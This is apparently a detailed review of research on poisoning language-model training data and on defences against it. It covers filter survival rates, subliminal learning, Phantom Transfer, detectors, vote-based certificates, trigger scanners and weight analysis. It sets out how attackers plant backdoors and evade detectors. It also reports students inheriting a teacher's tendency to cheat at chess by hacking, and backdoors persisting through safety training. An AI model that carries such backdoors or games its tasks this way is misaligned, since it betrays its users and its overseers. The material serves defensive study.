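
| Poison and pipeline | Share surviving | Documents to plant |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code, StarCoder2 | 93.6% | 268 |
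| Faulty text, C4 | 50.8% | 493 |
| Faulty text, FineWeb | 13.0% | 1,924 |
| Comments on suitable pages, Dolma 3 | 3.9% | about 6,300 |
| Faulty text, DCLM | 0.1% | about 250,000 |

The last row is very uncertain, because 0.1% of the 968 text documents tested is a single document. The formula also gives only an average, so an attacker who planted 268 code files would end up with fewer than 250 survivors more than a third of the time. Planting 275 would almost always be enough if each file's survival were independent of the others'.

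The calculation assumes that the surviving documents are as potent as the ones the filters removed. They may be weaker, because most of the harmful answers in the rewriting test survived but lost their triggers, and a model can't learn to respond to a trigger from a document that no longer contains it. Survivors could also be stronger. If a model learns as much from repeats as from new documents, 36 documents that Dolma 3's pipeline repeated seven times would supply 252 examples.

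Nobody has shown that 250 faulty programs or short comments would affect a model as much as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment did, so the table is better for comparing pipelines than for predicting the results of a real attack.

Even so, the formula shows why Hu and colleagues say a filter would need near-perfect recall, meaning it catches almost all the poison. A filter that catches half of it only doubles the number of documents the attacker needs. Catching 90% raises that number to 2,500, and catching 99% raises it to 25,000.

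Model developers already discard 99% of the web, so they can tolerate more false positives than a security team can. If a poison filter wrongly flagged 1% of Dolma 3's 3.15 billion web documents, the developer could delete all 31.5 million. The difficulty is finding any measurement that separates poison from ordinary text.

### The case for filtering less

Developers may soon have a reason to filter less. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that large models trained for long enough did best with no filter. They made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, going over the same text many times, and measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner datasets.

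The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. When Mohri and colleagues added other web documents with the words in random order, the 330-million-parameter model ended up better than without them, even when the scrambled text was several times the size of the original sample. With eight times as much scrambled text as real text, the model had not caught up by the end of training, though it was still improving.

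Filtering still helps when computing power is limited. Mohri and colleagues project that training on a 240-trillion-token Common Crawl collection without filtering it would become the better choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far.

This finding is about junk data and provides little evidence about deliberate poisoning. Mohri and colleagues judged their models by how well they predicted clean text. A good score would not show that the unfiltered data was safe, because the backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues trained also did well on ordinary tasks.

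Mohri and colleagues distinguish junk from wrong answers. They expect a model to learn a false claim, such as that Copenhagen is the capital of France, if it appears often enough in the training data. To see how common such errors are, they looked for web documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model sort them. Documents that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. This is reassuring about accidental errors, but the data predates 2023, and therefore Poison Fountain. An attacker can also concentrate on a subject that few other people write about.

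They also give a simple mathematical model of when a filter helps. Suppose a language model answers a question by taking a vote among its training examples, and examples that resemble the question count for more. Let p be the right answer's share of the vote. Let r be the share of wrong examples that the filter keeps, divided by the share of right examples that it keeps. Their result implies that the right answer's share after filtering is

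p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)r)

The filter helps only if r, the fraction of wrong answers it keeps divided by the fraction of right answers it keeps, is less than 1. The StarCoder2 pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code. If Poison Fountain's code counts as wrong and ordinary code as right, r ≈ 0.985. If the vote started out evenly split, filtering would raise the right answer's share from 50% to 50.4%.

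For a backdoor, the examples containing the trigger matter most. Almost none of those are clean, so p is close to zero, and the filter would have to remove nearly all the poisoned examples to change the outcome.

Dropping the quality filters would make it only slightly easier to poison training data with faulty code, since an attacker would need 250 files instead of 268. It would make poisoning through comments much easier. If Dolma 3 had no filters after text extraction, an attacker could get 250 comments into the training data by posting on about 350 suitable pages instead of 6,300. A developer who wanted the extra text could offset this by setting the extractor to leave out comments, which doesn't require judging quality.

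## Poisoned data that reads as harmless

The web filters let through programs with swapped branches and a comment denying that Australia has gravity, both of which a careful reader could have caught. Other attacks use documents that look harmless individually, even to a careful reader. Most of these attacks target fine-tuning, where the datasets are small and often written by other models.

### Subliminal learning

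Developers often use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher). In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can pick up the teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. A teacher with a system prompt to love owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The numbers contained no mention of owls, so filtering out such mentions would not have helped.

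Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in code and in written-out reasoning. The traits passed to student models included misaligned behaviour as well as a preference for owls. A coding model trained on the output of a tampered model could therefore acquire the traits that the tampering introduced.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains this. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise it, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, if both started from the same model. A simple version is easy to derive. Let δ be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let J be the matrix that gives the change in a model's outputs for a small change in its parameters. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by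 about Jδ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJδ, and

δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

So the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The argument fails for unrelated models because δ is no longer small.

The theorem doesn't explain why numbers affect answers about animals. Zur and colleagues suggested that some number tokens and animal tokens are entangled, so raising the probability of one raises the other's. Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect persisted without entangled tokens. They traced it to a few "divergence tokens", those where teachers with different preferences would have written something different. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving those tokens out of training mostly stops the transfer.

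*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers the fullest explanation so far. While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the activations to shift the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student that learns to imitate those numbers learns a similar shift, which also changes its answers about animals. Removing the vector from the teacher while it was writing eliminated nearly all of the effect, and removing the learned shift from the student eliminated more than half.

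This account also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of the 16 animals, the vector could not make the original model prefer that animal, and the student models did not learn to prefer it either.

### When traits transfer and when they don't

The early experiments suggested that teacher and student had to share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on small open models whose training histories differ in known ways. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the chosen animal more than every control student did:

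| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability, successful runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared model is therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually tiny without one. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only when they trained a small set of added parameters with an adaptive optimiser, which scales each parameter's updates separately, but Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the parameters with a plain optimiser at a much higher learning rate.

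In one family of models, much of the signal was in how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer remained in that family, but only 5–36% remained in another.

A dataset can be poisoned even if a student model trained on it doesn't pick up the trait, such as a preference. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found datasets that had almost no effect on two Llama models under the usual training recipe. When they added 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt, the same kind of data transferred the preference. A developer who tests a dataset with one recipe and then trains with another could miss a trait that the final model picks up.

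Subliminal learning needs far more data than the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor. Demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of generated examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trait that passed to a student model through an LLM judge's scores during reinforcement learning, rather than through text. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge and student were built on different models.

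### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A one-line prompt is enough to produce a love of owls, so the fact that this preference transfers between models is little evidence that more complicated behaviour would too. Dubiński and colleagues tried to transfer harder behaviours, always between copies of the same model.

Researchers trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write number sequences. A student model trained on those sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of those with men's names. It had learned both the trigger and the response from data that contained neither names nor French. It also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with women's names that the teacher had never trained on.

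In another experiment, the researchers steered a teacher model to cheat at a chess game that it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the board. Student models trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. This cheating is closer to the behaviour a company would worry about in a coding agent, though the test was still a game with an obvious way to cheat.

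Both students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens at each position, not just on its text. A developer distilling from a downloaded model would have these probabilities, but an attacker can't put them in a web page. In one test, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, while a student trained on its text alone explained none. Text was enough to pass on the easier skill of counting letters. Students trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% accuracy.

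### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapts subliminal learning to work between unrelated models. A teacher model, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, answered the instructions in Alpaca, a public set of 52,000. It was given a system prompt to feel positively about one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and was asked to be brief.

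They then removed any answer that might reveal the target. About 100 word patterns caught direct and indirect references, such as "Parliament" and "sterling" for the United Kingdom. They gave an LLM judge, GPT-5.1-mini, an explanation of the attack, had it rate each remaining answer three times, and discarded any answer rated above zero even once. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

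Students trained on it still picked up the preference. Draganov and colleagues asked each student 50 versions of "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on clean data almost never did. They tried 11 defences, one of which was simply to delete 10% of the data at random as a comparison. The table gives the attack success rate, as a share of questions, for GPT-4.1 mini trained on Gemma's answers:

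| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% deleted | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word counts compared with a clean copy | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| LLM judge that knows the attack and target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on the actual poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Rewriting worked best for Catholicism and Reagan, but across the four targets the model still named the target in 22–52% of answers. The classifier stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three. The attack still had success rates of 30–82% against four methods that look for odd clusters or outliers among numerical representations of the examples.

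The informed judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A judge that was not told about the attack flagged at most 1.2%, although it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. The judges caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, including one that hid information in a code, when the judge was given the codebook. But the Phantom Transfer data had already been through the same judge model three times, so it is unsurprising that a fourth pass found little. Any attacker with access to a similar judge can screen their data in the same way.

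Some of the answers the judge removed provide a clue to how the attack works. One from the pro-UK dataset listed "bin liners" among the things people forget when planning a party, where an American would have written "trash bags". Draganov and colleagues suggest that many models learn the same loose associations between wording and subjects in pretraining, which would explain why the preference transfers between models. They mostly failed to reproduce the attack with steering vectors, so the explanation Blank and colleagues give for owls may not apply here.

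This attack would be hard to use against a developer who mixes data from many sources. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Clean data therefore dilutes this attack, as it does other poison without a trigger. People who fine-tune on a single dataset made by a stranger are most at risk.

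Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoor version in which mentioning Reagan made models favour Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 examples were poisoned, and the backdoor survived both the informed judge and rewriting.

### Filters on fine-tuning data

Many developers score fine-tuning examples for quality and keep only the best. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, tested whether this also removes poisoned examples meant to weaken a model's safety training. The selection removed many openly harmful examples, which tend to score badly. In one case, though, it removed a larger proportion of the harmless examples than of the harmful ones, so the share of harmful examples rose.

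Poisoned examples that looked harmless got about the same quality scores as ordinary data. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 100 of these examples that had passed selection, it gave more harmful answers. They found that some of the examples change the model's parameters in much the same way as openly harmful ones do, which quality scores don't measure.

They then optimised poisoned examples for both quality score and harmful effect. Even when the filter discarded 90% of the data, it kept more than 90% of the poisoned examples developed from harmful originals. The resulting models scored 3.30 to 4.01 for harmfulness on a 1-to-5 scale.

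Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters more directly by mixing 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones. The poisoned examples looked like normal maths questions and requests for such questions, but they made the trained model more likely to reveal questions that other people had contributed. The researchers ran three anomaly detectors separately on the instructions, the responses and the two together, and had an LLM judge read the complete examples, for ten tests in all.

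They scored each test by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and a filter needs both high precision and high recall to score well. One detector found 40% of the poisoned instructions, but only 2% of what it flagged was poisoned, so its F1 was 0.038.

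Five of the ten tests found no poison. The best result came from applying the CVDD detector to the responses alone, which gave a precision of 0.369, a recall of 0.388 and an F1 of 0.378. The LLM judge had an F1 of 0.024. Its precision was 0.017, slightly worse than picking examples at random, since about 1.9% of the mixture was poisoned.

CVDD would have left about 60 poisoned examples in the data. Furukawa and Oprea found that 50 were enough to make one model reveal near-exact training questions 3.71 times as often as normal. The attack would probably have survived the filtering, though they did not test this by retraining on the filtered data.

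### Evidence spread across a dataset

A filter that reads one example at a time can miss a pattern that only appears across thousands. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that when a company lets customers fine-tune its models, an attacker can build an attack entirely from examples that are individually harmless.

The classifier from the Phantom Transfer experiments labelled each example as either clean or promoting one of the four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. That is far too inaccurate for deciding which examples to delete. But if it labelled 1,000 examples from one poisoned dataset and its errors were spread evenly, it would assign about 300 to the right target and about 175 to each alternative, so the defender could confidently reject the whole dataset.

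Voting works much less well when few examples are poisoned. If only 20 of the 1,000 were poisoned, the right target would gain two or three extra votes, too few to distinguish from chance.

Analysing the whole dataset, as word counts and clustering do, is not enough by itself either. Both methods failed against Phantom Transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's average activations on subliminal and ordinary data and found no sign of the hidden animal.

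Hu, Koyejo and Potts had more success with SALVE, which searches for the system prompt that would make a dataset's answers most probable. If a hidden prompt produced the data, that prompt should in theory fit best. SALVE first finds a list of numbers that works as a prompt, then has the model put it into words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. On number sequences from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, it identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It often did so even for data that had little effect on student models.

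SALVE also worked on a kind of poisoning that involves no new text. Hu, Koyejo and Potts selected 25,000 pairs of answers from an existing 740,000 that together made models sycophantic or malicious. For almost every model they tried, at least one run of SALVE produced a prompt that described the trait. SALVE almost always produced generic prompts from randomly chosen pairs. However, a single prompt may capture only the most obvious effect of a dataset, and SALVE sometimes adds invented details. The researchers also tested it mainly on datasets built to carry one trait.

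Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the trained model. They fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the parameter changes. A hidden trait should push the parameters in roughly the same direction every time, while the skills needed for each task vary. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average parameter change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions that vary most. Subtracting the right amount of what remained removed animal preferences without hurting performance on the tasks. Exaggerating it made the model bring up the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which tells a defender what the trait is. Egan and colleagues tested one model with 7 billion parameters and no backdoors, which may not leave such a consistent trace. *Channel Location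 Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found one kind of hidden behaviour that escaped every audit of the finished model.

### TraceGuard

The best filtering results come from captioned images. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *TraceGuard* that a few poisoned examples can change a model only if they reinforce one another, which should leave a pattern in the data however innocent each example looks. Their filter checks whether similar images have similar text and whether similar text goes with similar images. It also looks for phrases that recur across unrelated images. It ranks every example on several measures of this kind and removes those that rank highly on many of them.

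Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. When models were trained on the data TraceGuard had filtered, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 set-ups. In one set-up, the attack still succeeded 94% of the time even though TraceGuard had removed 91% of the poisoned examples.

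Li, Xiao and colleagues then tried to evade their own filter. Varying the wording of the poisoned captions did not help two of the attacks. For a third, using two alternative phrasings cut the share of poison removed from 100% to 12.67% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.55% to 16.49%. In another case, changing both images and text hid 99% of the poison from the filter, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87.40% to 8.07%. Evading the filter can therefore make an attack much weaker, though not always.

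TraceGuard did worse in the tests with less poison. For one attack, it missed the poison at all four of the rates below 5% that the researchers tried. By comparison, the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment made up far less than 1% of the training data. TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of the examples from clean single-source datasets and 20% from a clean mixture of sources. Because it depends on comparing images with captions, a developer could not use it on source code or security logs without something to replace the images.

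## Defences against poisoning that do not rely on spotting it

Some defences limit the effect that poisoned examples can have once they are in the training data. The strictest come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that an output cannot change unless an attacker alters more than a stated number of training examples.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Many certificates build on the method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which divides the training data into parts that share no examples, trains a separate model on each part, and has the models vote on every answer. A hash function turns each example into a number that decides which part it goes to. The number depends only on the example, so adding a poisoned one doesn't move the others. Training also has to be repeatable, with sorted data and fixed random seeds, so that adding or removing one example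 can change only one model, and so only one vote.

Suppose the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b. Levine and Feizi assume the worst, that a single poisoned example is enough to make a model switch from the winner to the runner-up. Each switch narrows the gap by two, because one answer loses a vote and the other gains it. After m poisoned examples the gap is at least

(a − m) − (b + m) = a − b − 2m

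so the answer cannot change as long as m < (a − b)/2.

Suppose the company with the AI code reviewer used 50 models, and 38 voted to reject a change while 12 voted to approve it. An attacker with 12 poisoned examples could at most bring the vote to 26–24, and the reviewer would still reject the change. With 13, the attacker could force a tie. If ties count as rejections, which would be sensible here, the attacker would need 14 to get the change approved.

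Editing an existing example counts as two alterations, because it removes one version and adds another, which may end up in a different part. A certificate for 12 alterations therefore covers only six edits.

The company can use this method without clean data because the bound works in both directions. If the vote is 38 to 12 and attackers added no more than 12 examples, a reviewer trained without those examples would have given the same answer, even if the change under review contains a trigger.

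### What the vote costs

Certifying a model against the 250-document attack would take far more than 50 models. Even if all 50 agreed, 25 poisoned examples could force a tie. Ruling out 250 requires a gap of more than 500 votes, which means at least 501 models in complete agreement, or about 960 if they split in the same proportions as 38 to 12. Splitting the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model 501 ways would leave 519 million tokens per model, enough for only 26 million parameters by the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule.

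Models trained on less data also make more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 for training, Levine and Feizi's vote was right 70.2% of the time with 50 parts, 55.7% with 250 and 44.5% with 1,000. Going from 50 to 250 parts also weakened the protection. With 50 parts, at least half of the test images were certain to keep the right answer after nine alterations to the training data, but with 250 parts this fell to five. The method did much better on handwritten digits, which a model can learn from few examples. With 1,200 parts, it was 95.9% accurate, and half of the test images were certain to keep the right answer after 448 alterations.

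Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried a harder task with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A single model was right 52.5% of the time, a vote of three models 35.9%, and a vote of 16 models 18.3%. They used smaller models when there were more of them, so total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9. Answering still took six to eight times as long with 16 models as with one.

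A cleverer defence may not avoid this limitation. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a model needs n clean examples to learn a task, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. For a task that takes 10,000 examples to learn, a dataset of a million could tolerate roughly 100. The paper proves this in several cases. If it holds in general, splitting and voting is close to the best possible defence, and stronger certificates will require models that learn from less data.

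In practice, a vote among models resists more poisoning than it can certify, because one poisoned example rarely flips a model. A vote among 16 models can certify resistance to at most eight alterations. When Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor with 32 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on 70.3% of test images against a single model and 22.5% against 16 models. With 128 poisoned images, the benefit shrank, and the rates were 95.0% and 83.5%.

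Splitting the training data might therefore weaken the 250-document attack, though without a certified guarantee. If 250 documents were divided among 16 models, each model would get about 16, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few at every model size they tried. An attacker might need about 4,000 documents to reach 250 per model, although this is an extrapolation. A developer could at least train 16 models with 800 million parameters each, whereas 501 tiny models would be of little use for reviewing code.

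### Certificates for generated text

A classifier picks one answer from a list, but when a language model writes text, one changed token can alter everything that follows. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the voting method to this case. It distinguishes stability, which means that poisoned examples cannot change the text at all, from validity, which means that they may change the text but cannot produce a particular harmful output.

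Suppose 50 models vote on an agent's next tool call, with 30 votes to read a file, 15 to search for one and five to delete it. Eight poisoned examples could switch eight votes from reading to searching, which would then win by 23 votes to 22, so the agent's choice is guaranteed not to change only with up to seven poisoned examples. Making it delete the file would take 13, which would give deletion 18 votes, reading 17 and searching 15. A company that worries only about deletion can claim a stronger guarantee, covering up to 12 poisoned examples.

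Ghitu and Wicker tested this on a real tool-calling dataset with 150 tools and 50,000 examples. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, each on 100 examples. For the median test request, an attacker would have to make at least 249 alterations (0.5% of the dataset) to produce a different valid tool call. This is close to the maximum that 500 models can certify, so the copies must have been nearly unanimous.

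The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A certificate protects wrong choices as well as correct ones. Ghitu and Wicker did not compare the vote with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much splitting the examples reduces accuracy. Running the copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require much more hardware.

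They also certified preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They trained 20 copies each of three models and calculated how often nine alterations could not make the first token of an answer match a harmful one:

| Model | Prompts certified one at a time | 100 prompts certified together |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 54.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 26.2% | 95.5% |
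| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | 38.6% | 92.6% |

The figures above 90% apply to an attacker who has to spread nine alterations across 100 prompts. An attacker who wants a single bad answer, such as one approved code change, faces only the guarantee for individual prompts, which is much weaker. Stability was weaker still, because under a simple vote the first token was guaranteed to stay the same after nine alterations for only 9.6% to 45.5% of prompts.

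The vote again did better against a real attack than its certificates suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that models would mention a chosen company, politician or topic after a trigger. In the worst case, mentions rose by 48.9 percentage points in a single model and by 5.7 points under the vote. Each of the 20 voting copies had a twentieth as much training as the single model, which may explain part of the difference.

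These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. Every copy starts from the same pretrained model, so if that model already has a backdoor, all the copies may inherit it and vote for the attacker's answer. That unanimous vote would give the attacker's answer the strongest possible certificate.

### Making a model less sensitive

A developer can also try to weaken backdoors in a single model. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) studied a training penalty on the input gradient, the rate at which a model's error changes when its input changes slightly. A backdoor can make a model unusually sensitive to its trigger, and the penalty reduces that sensitivity.

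The penalty also makes the model worse at learning. Granziol proved that in kernel ridge regression, a simplified mathematical model of a very wide neural network, a stronger penalty always reduces the ability to fit the training data. In experiments with image classifiers, stronger penalties lowered both the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean images. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images helped when combined with the penalty. The proof covers only this penalty and does not rule out another kind of defence that harms learning less, although Granziol calls the trade-off unavoidable.

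The same analysis explains why some poison is hard to detect afterwards. For one common type of kernel, Granziol derives

Λ = (r²/ℓ⁴)(Δf)²

where Δf is the poison's effect on the output and Λ is the unusual sensitivity that a detector could measure. The distance r separates the triggered input from the poisoned examples, and ℓ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. If r is much smaller than ℓ, Λ can be close to zero while Δf remains large. The attack then works but leaves almost nothing for this kind of detector to find. Granziol did not test language models, whose inputs change by whole tokens and not by tiny amounts.

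### Searching a finished model for its trigger

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect the training data or change how the developer trained it, so it can only examine the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that does this by exploiting models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner gives a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and has the model continue the text under 510 different settings. It then collects strings that recur in the output and tests whether they have the effects of a trigger, such as making the model's answers unusually predictable.

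The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. These models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

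The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, since part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor, but its users have to decide which kinds of misbehaviour to measure. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues counted a string as a trigger if it at least doubled the rate of security flaws. They mainly tested fixed triggers learned in fine-tuning, and they didn't test the scanner against an attacker who had adapted to it. They warn that such an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of its trigger.

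Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt, a simpler procedure than the scanner's, and only one was related to the backdoor. Even though Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor made the model do, their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An attacker could also require two phrases at once, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message, as in a type of backdoor tested in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). A scanner that tries one string at a time would probably miss such a backdoor.

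*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a way to find backdoor triggers without access to a model's internals. The researchers fed six fine-tuned open-weight models their own outputs as new prompts. This revealed a trigger in 2.16% of rounds overall, but found none in one of the models. On clean models, the method raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 independent rounds is 29%.

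### Reading the parameters

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method compares its parameters with those of the original model and asks which token the changes affect most. It uses at least five clean fine-tuned models to learn which changes are normal. Khilar tested it mainly on models with fewer than 500 million parameters, then tried to defeat it:

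| Attacker's strategy | Triggers found |
|---|---|
| No evasion | 14 of 14 |
| Leave the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Leave those layers unchanged, then retrain them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Hide the backdoor above the first 13 layers and fill those layers with decoy changes | 0 of 16 |
| Train the model to suppress the signal that the method measures | 0 of 2 at every strength |

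After the attacker trained models to suppress the signal, the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed the same. Adding decoy changes also had no downside for the attacker if they were random noise. In the models trained to suppress the signal, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, so a better way of combining the measurements might recover it. A version of the method designed to detect backdoors flagged none of six clean models.

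Analysing a model's parameters for poisoning may work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a detector of poisoned add-on parameters that scored 1.00 at a model size of 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, also concluded that this kind of analysis works best on small models.

Khilar summarises proofs that, under some cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who directly sets the parameters of certain networks can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. These proofs don't cover an attacker who can only supply poisoned data. A backdoor that a model can learn from examples may be easier for a defender to reconstruct, as Kaneko has argued.

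### Watching activations and retraining

A company can also monitor a model's activations while it works. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on activations detected when a backdoor was about to act, scoring above 0.99 on the same scale. Some worked without examples of the trigger. However, researchers had built these backdoored models for experiments, and other backdoors are harder to detect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), two activation-based detectors did about as well as chance on a trigger that depended on information about the user. The paper's own method, which doesn't depend on activation patterns, was nearly perfect, even on a model trained to evade activation-based detectors. That model was not trained to evade the new method.

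Detecting a trigger inside a model doesn't show a defender what to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the model's response. Suppressing certain other features stopped the backdoor.

Retraining is a more common remedy, but further training on clean data weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors only slowly. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and training the model on adversarial prompts made the backdoors harder to detect. Specialised methods have done better. One version of *BackFlush* (2026) cut attack success rates from 95–99% to under 1%. Another cut them to 1–4% but left the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

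A backdoor may remain even if the attack success rate is low after retraining, so *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measures whether an agent still recognises its trigger separately from whether it carries out the attack.

### Records of where data came from

Developers can keep out some poison by controlling how data reaches them. A content hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does. If a dataset includes a hash for each item, developers can reject downloads that no longer match, which helps against attackers who buy expired domains listed in the dataset. But a hash can't reveal poison that was already there when the dataset's makers computed the hash. Checking hashes also rejects harmless updates, which are common on web pages.

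A fixed snapshot avoids that problem by storing the text itself. Later edits to the original pages don't affect anyone who trains on the snapshot, and investigators can return to the exact data if someone discovers an attack. However, an attacker who can predict when the archive will copy a page can edit it just beforehand, and the snapshot will keep that edit even if a moderator reverts it an hour later.

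A digital signature on a dataset or model shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. This would stop an attacker from swapping a trusted publisher's model for a poisoned copy. It does not show whether the publisher was honest or careful. Anyone could sign a Phantom Transfer dataset, and a reputable company could sign a model without knowing that it had a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors in a model's parameters from malicious code in its files, which malware scanners can look for.

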